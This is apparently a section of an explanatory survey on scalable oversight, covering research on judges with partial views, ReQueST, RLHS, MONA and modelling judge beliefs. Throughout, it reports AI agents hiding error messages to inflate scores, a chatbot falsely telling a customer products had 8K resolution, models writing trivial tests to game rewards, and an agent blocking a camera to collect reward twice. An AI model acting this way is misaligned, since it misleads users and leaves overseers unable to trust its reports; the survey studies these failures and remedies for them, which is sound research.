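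### Judges who see only part of the scene

People can also mislabel cases that they have looked at. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stopped between the ball and the camera. People believed that it was holding the ball, and their approval trained it to stop there.

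Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out when this happens. The judge sees an observation, forms a belief about what really occurred, and scores the average result under that belief:

judge's score = sum over possible histories of (believed probability × true return)

In their example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one −1, and a judge who sees an empty log believes there is an 80% chance that the installation worked. The judge then scores an empty log at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. Suppose also that the agent can prove its success with a long log, with a penalty of 0.3 for wasted time.

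| What the agent does | What the judge sees | True return | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails and shows the error | An error | −1 | −1 |
| Fails and hides the error | An empty log | −1 | 0.6 |
| Succeeds quietly | An empty log | 1 | 0.6 |
| Succeeds and writes a long log | Proof of success | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Training on these scores produces two bad behaviors. After a failure, the agent hides the error, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. After a success, it wastes time on a long log, which they call overjustification. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, a policy that maximizes the judge's scores but is not truly the best must show at least one of these behaviors.

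The result assumes that the judge's beliefs about the agent lag behind its behavior. A judge who knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly would score it correctly on average. After seeing enough hidden errors, a judge would stop trusting empty logs. This is a reason to collect fresh labels and use assistants that inspect the full log, but somebody still has to discover the hidden errors first.

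### Labelling behaviour before it happens

One remedy for missing labels is to ask people about situations that have not occurred. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a runaway train. One rule is to minimise the number of people harmed, and another is never to divert the train towards anyone. The rules lead to the same choice whenever one track is empty or the train is already heading for the smaller group. They differ only if the train is heading for the larger group and the other track also has people on it, so that is the case to ask about.

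Their method, ReQueST, first trains a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then uses this model to invent four kinds of behaviour:

- behaviour on which several reward models disagree
- behaviour with a very high predicted reward, which may reveal reward hacking
- behaviour with a very low predicted reward, which adds examples of danger
- behaviour unlike any that people have already labelled

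A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the reward models train on these labels. The agent trains only after this process ends, so people can label dangerous states without the agent having to enter them.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started near the goal and far from the trap during training, but near the trap in the final test. With ReQueST, the reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered one. The comparison methods used labels only for behaviour from the training environment. They learned about no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

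Reddy and colleagues designed this task to show what happens when ordinary training never reaches the danger. A program with access to the true reward supplied the labels. In a second test, on handwritten digits, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the final test used 0 to 4, but the model that generated the images had already been trained on all ten. These experiments show that the method can get labels for cases missing from the training environment when its model of the world contains them, but not that it can generate dangers outside that model.

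People can also find invented situations hard to judge. In a car-racing game, ReQueST worked best when it kept to realistic sequences, but in the trap task it needed to ignore realism. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues later used the method with human contractors on a task of collecting objects in a 3D world. The agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning.

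In the cleaning robot example, ReQueST might generate a scene of the robot sweeping dirt under the rug before the robot had tried it. A person would label the scene correctly only if it showed them what was under the rug.

### Judging after simulated consequences

When the consequences of advice come late, a trainer can simulate them before asking for a judgement. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with shopping advice in *RLHS*. A chatbot was given the features of three products, and a customer had to ask it about them before buying. If customers rate the advice straight away, a chatbot can get a high rating by raising false hopes. For example, one trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, when neither did.

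In RLHS, a language model simulates the customer's purchase and its outcome, and the judge rates the advice only after seeing both. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so false claims can't make the product look better. Liang and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter language model as both judge and simulator, and trained smaller models on 10,000 of its comparisons.

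They then tested an 8-billion-parameter chatbot with 200 people. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Training | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | True utility | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
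| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, people liked the two chatbots about equally. The first chatbot's average utility was negative, so its customers would have been better off, on average, buying nothing.

The improvement also carried over to tasks outside shopping. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, training with simulated outcomes raised the chatbot's average score for avoiding false statements from 0.44 to 0.50, while training with immediate ratings left it at 0.43. Simulated outcomes also raised the score for refusing improper requests for private information from 0.62 to 0.71, while immediate ratings lowered it to 0.58. A measure of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) barely changed, from 0.685 to 0.667. These results suggest that honesty learned on tasks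 with checkable outcomes can carry over to other subjects. But the changes are modest and were measured on written questions, so they are weak evidence about how agents would behave with new powers or opportunities.

The method works only as well as its simulator. Liang and colleagues point out that errors in the simulation give the chatbot no reason to mislead the customer, because nothing the chatbot says can change those errors. Training can still exploit them, though. If the simulator wrongly predicts that people will be happy with a certain television, the chatbot earns a high reward for recommending it. The outcome in the shopping task depended on a short list of known features, but for a new drug or an economic policy, nobody may know where the simulator is wrong.

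### Approving one step at a time

A different approach is to stop training from rewarding plans that no judge understands. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, do this by training each step on its own reward only. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with the rewards that follow it, so an early step can earn credit by making a later check easier to cheat. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes that credit:

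reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what the step led to. An agent can still learn to take steps with long-term benefits, but only if the overseer expects those steps to help.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much of the task they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, which made the program easy to write. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did poorly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward and wrote better programs.

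For example, suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 1, and the program then earns an average of 0.6 with thorough tests and 1 with trivial ones. Ordinary training favours trivial tests because their total is 2, compared with 1.6 for thorough tests. Under MONA, both kinds of test earn 1 at the first step, so an overseer who adds even 0.1 for variety can make training favour thorough tests without having to foresee the cheating.

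In another experiment, an agent in a small grid world could push a block in front of a camera and then collect a reward twice. The agent learned to do this under ordinary training but not under MONA. The cleaning robot that sweeps dirt under the rug is a similar case if it lifts the rug in one step and sweeps in the next. An overseer who sees no use for lifting the rug will not approve it. But if sweeping dirt under the rug is a single step and the overseer sees only the camera picture, MONA gives it the full reward.

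Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that the agent still has a reason to mislead whoever approves its steps. The method can also prevent good actions that the overseer doesn't expect. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol after a move that experts first took for a mistake, and an overseer might well have rejected that move. For this reason the researchers don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they consider the risks limited. Byrnes considers it too restrictive even for future systems, because very capable agents will probably need long-term goals. Approval also has to stay independent of results. When Farquhar and colleagues let approval depend on results, cheating over several steps could return.

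### Modelling what the judge believes

The last remedy keeps the mistaken judgements but interprets them differently. If trainers know that the judge believed the robot hand was holding the ball, they can treat the approval as approval of holding the ball, not of hovering in front of it. The mistaken judgement is then still evidence of what the judge wants.

Lang and Forré give the example of a judge who scores computer code by adding up points for the features the judge believes are present, including 1 point for valid code. A program that seems valid and has no other notable features gets a score of 1, even if it contains a security flaw that the judge missed. If the judge has never noticed a flaw in any program, the scores are equally consistent with a 10-point penalty for flaws and a 10-point bonus, so a trainer could end up rewarding flaws.

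If the judge does notice the flaw in another program and gives that program a score of −9, the flaw must be worth −10. This one well-chosen example settles the value of a feature that the judge often misses, so the trainer can correct the first program's score from 1 to −9, although the judge saw nothing wrong with it.

To do this, trainers must know what the judge believed about each program and have some way to tell that the first program has a flaw. They rarely have this knowledge. The method infers how much people care about a flaw but doesn't find the flaw. Lang and Forré suggest that a large language model's internal representations could supply both kinds of knowledge, but they have not tested this.

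Lang and colleagues also found that even with unlimited feedback and a perfect model of the judge's beliefs, several different rewards may fit the feedback, and choosing the wrong one can lead to arbitrarily high regret. In other cases the feedback is enough to identify the right reward, and the results of their small experiments improved when they modelled what the judge could not see. In the cleaning robot example, knowing that the judge believed the floor was clean would show that the judge wants a clean floor, but the trainer would still need the network or a person to detect the dirt under the rug.
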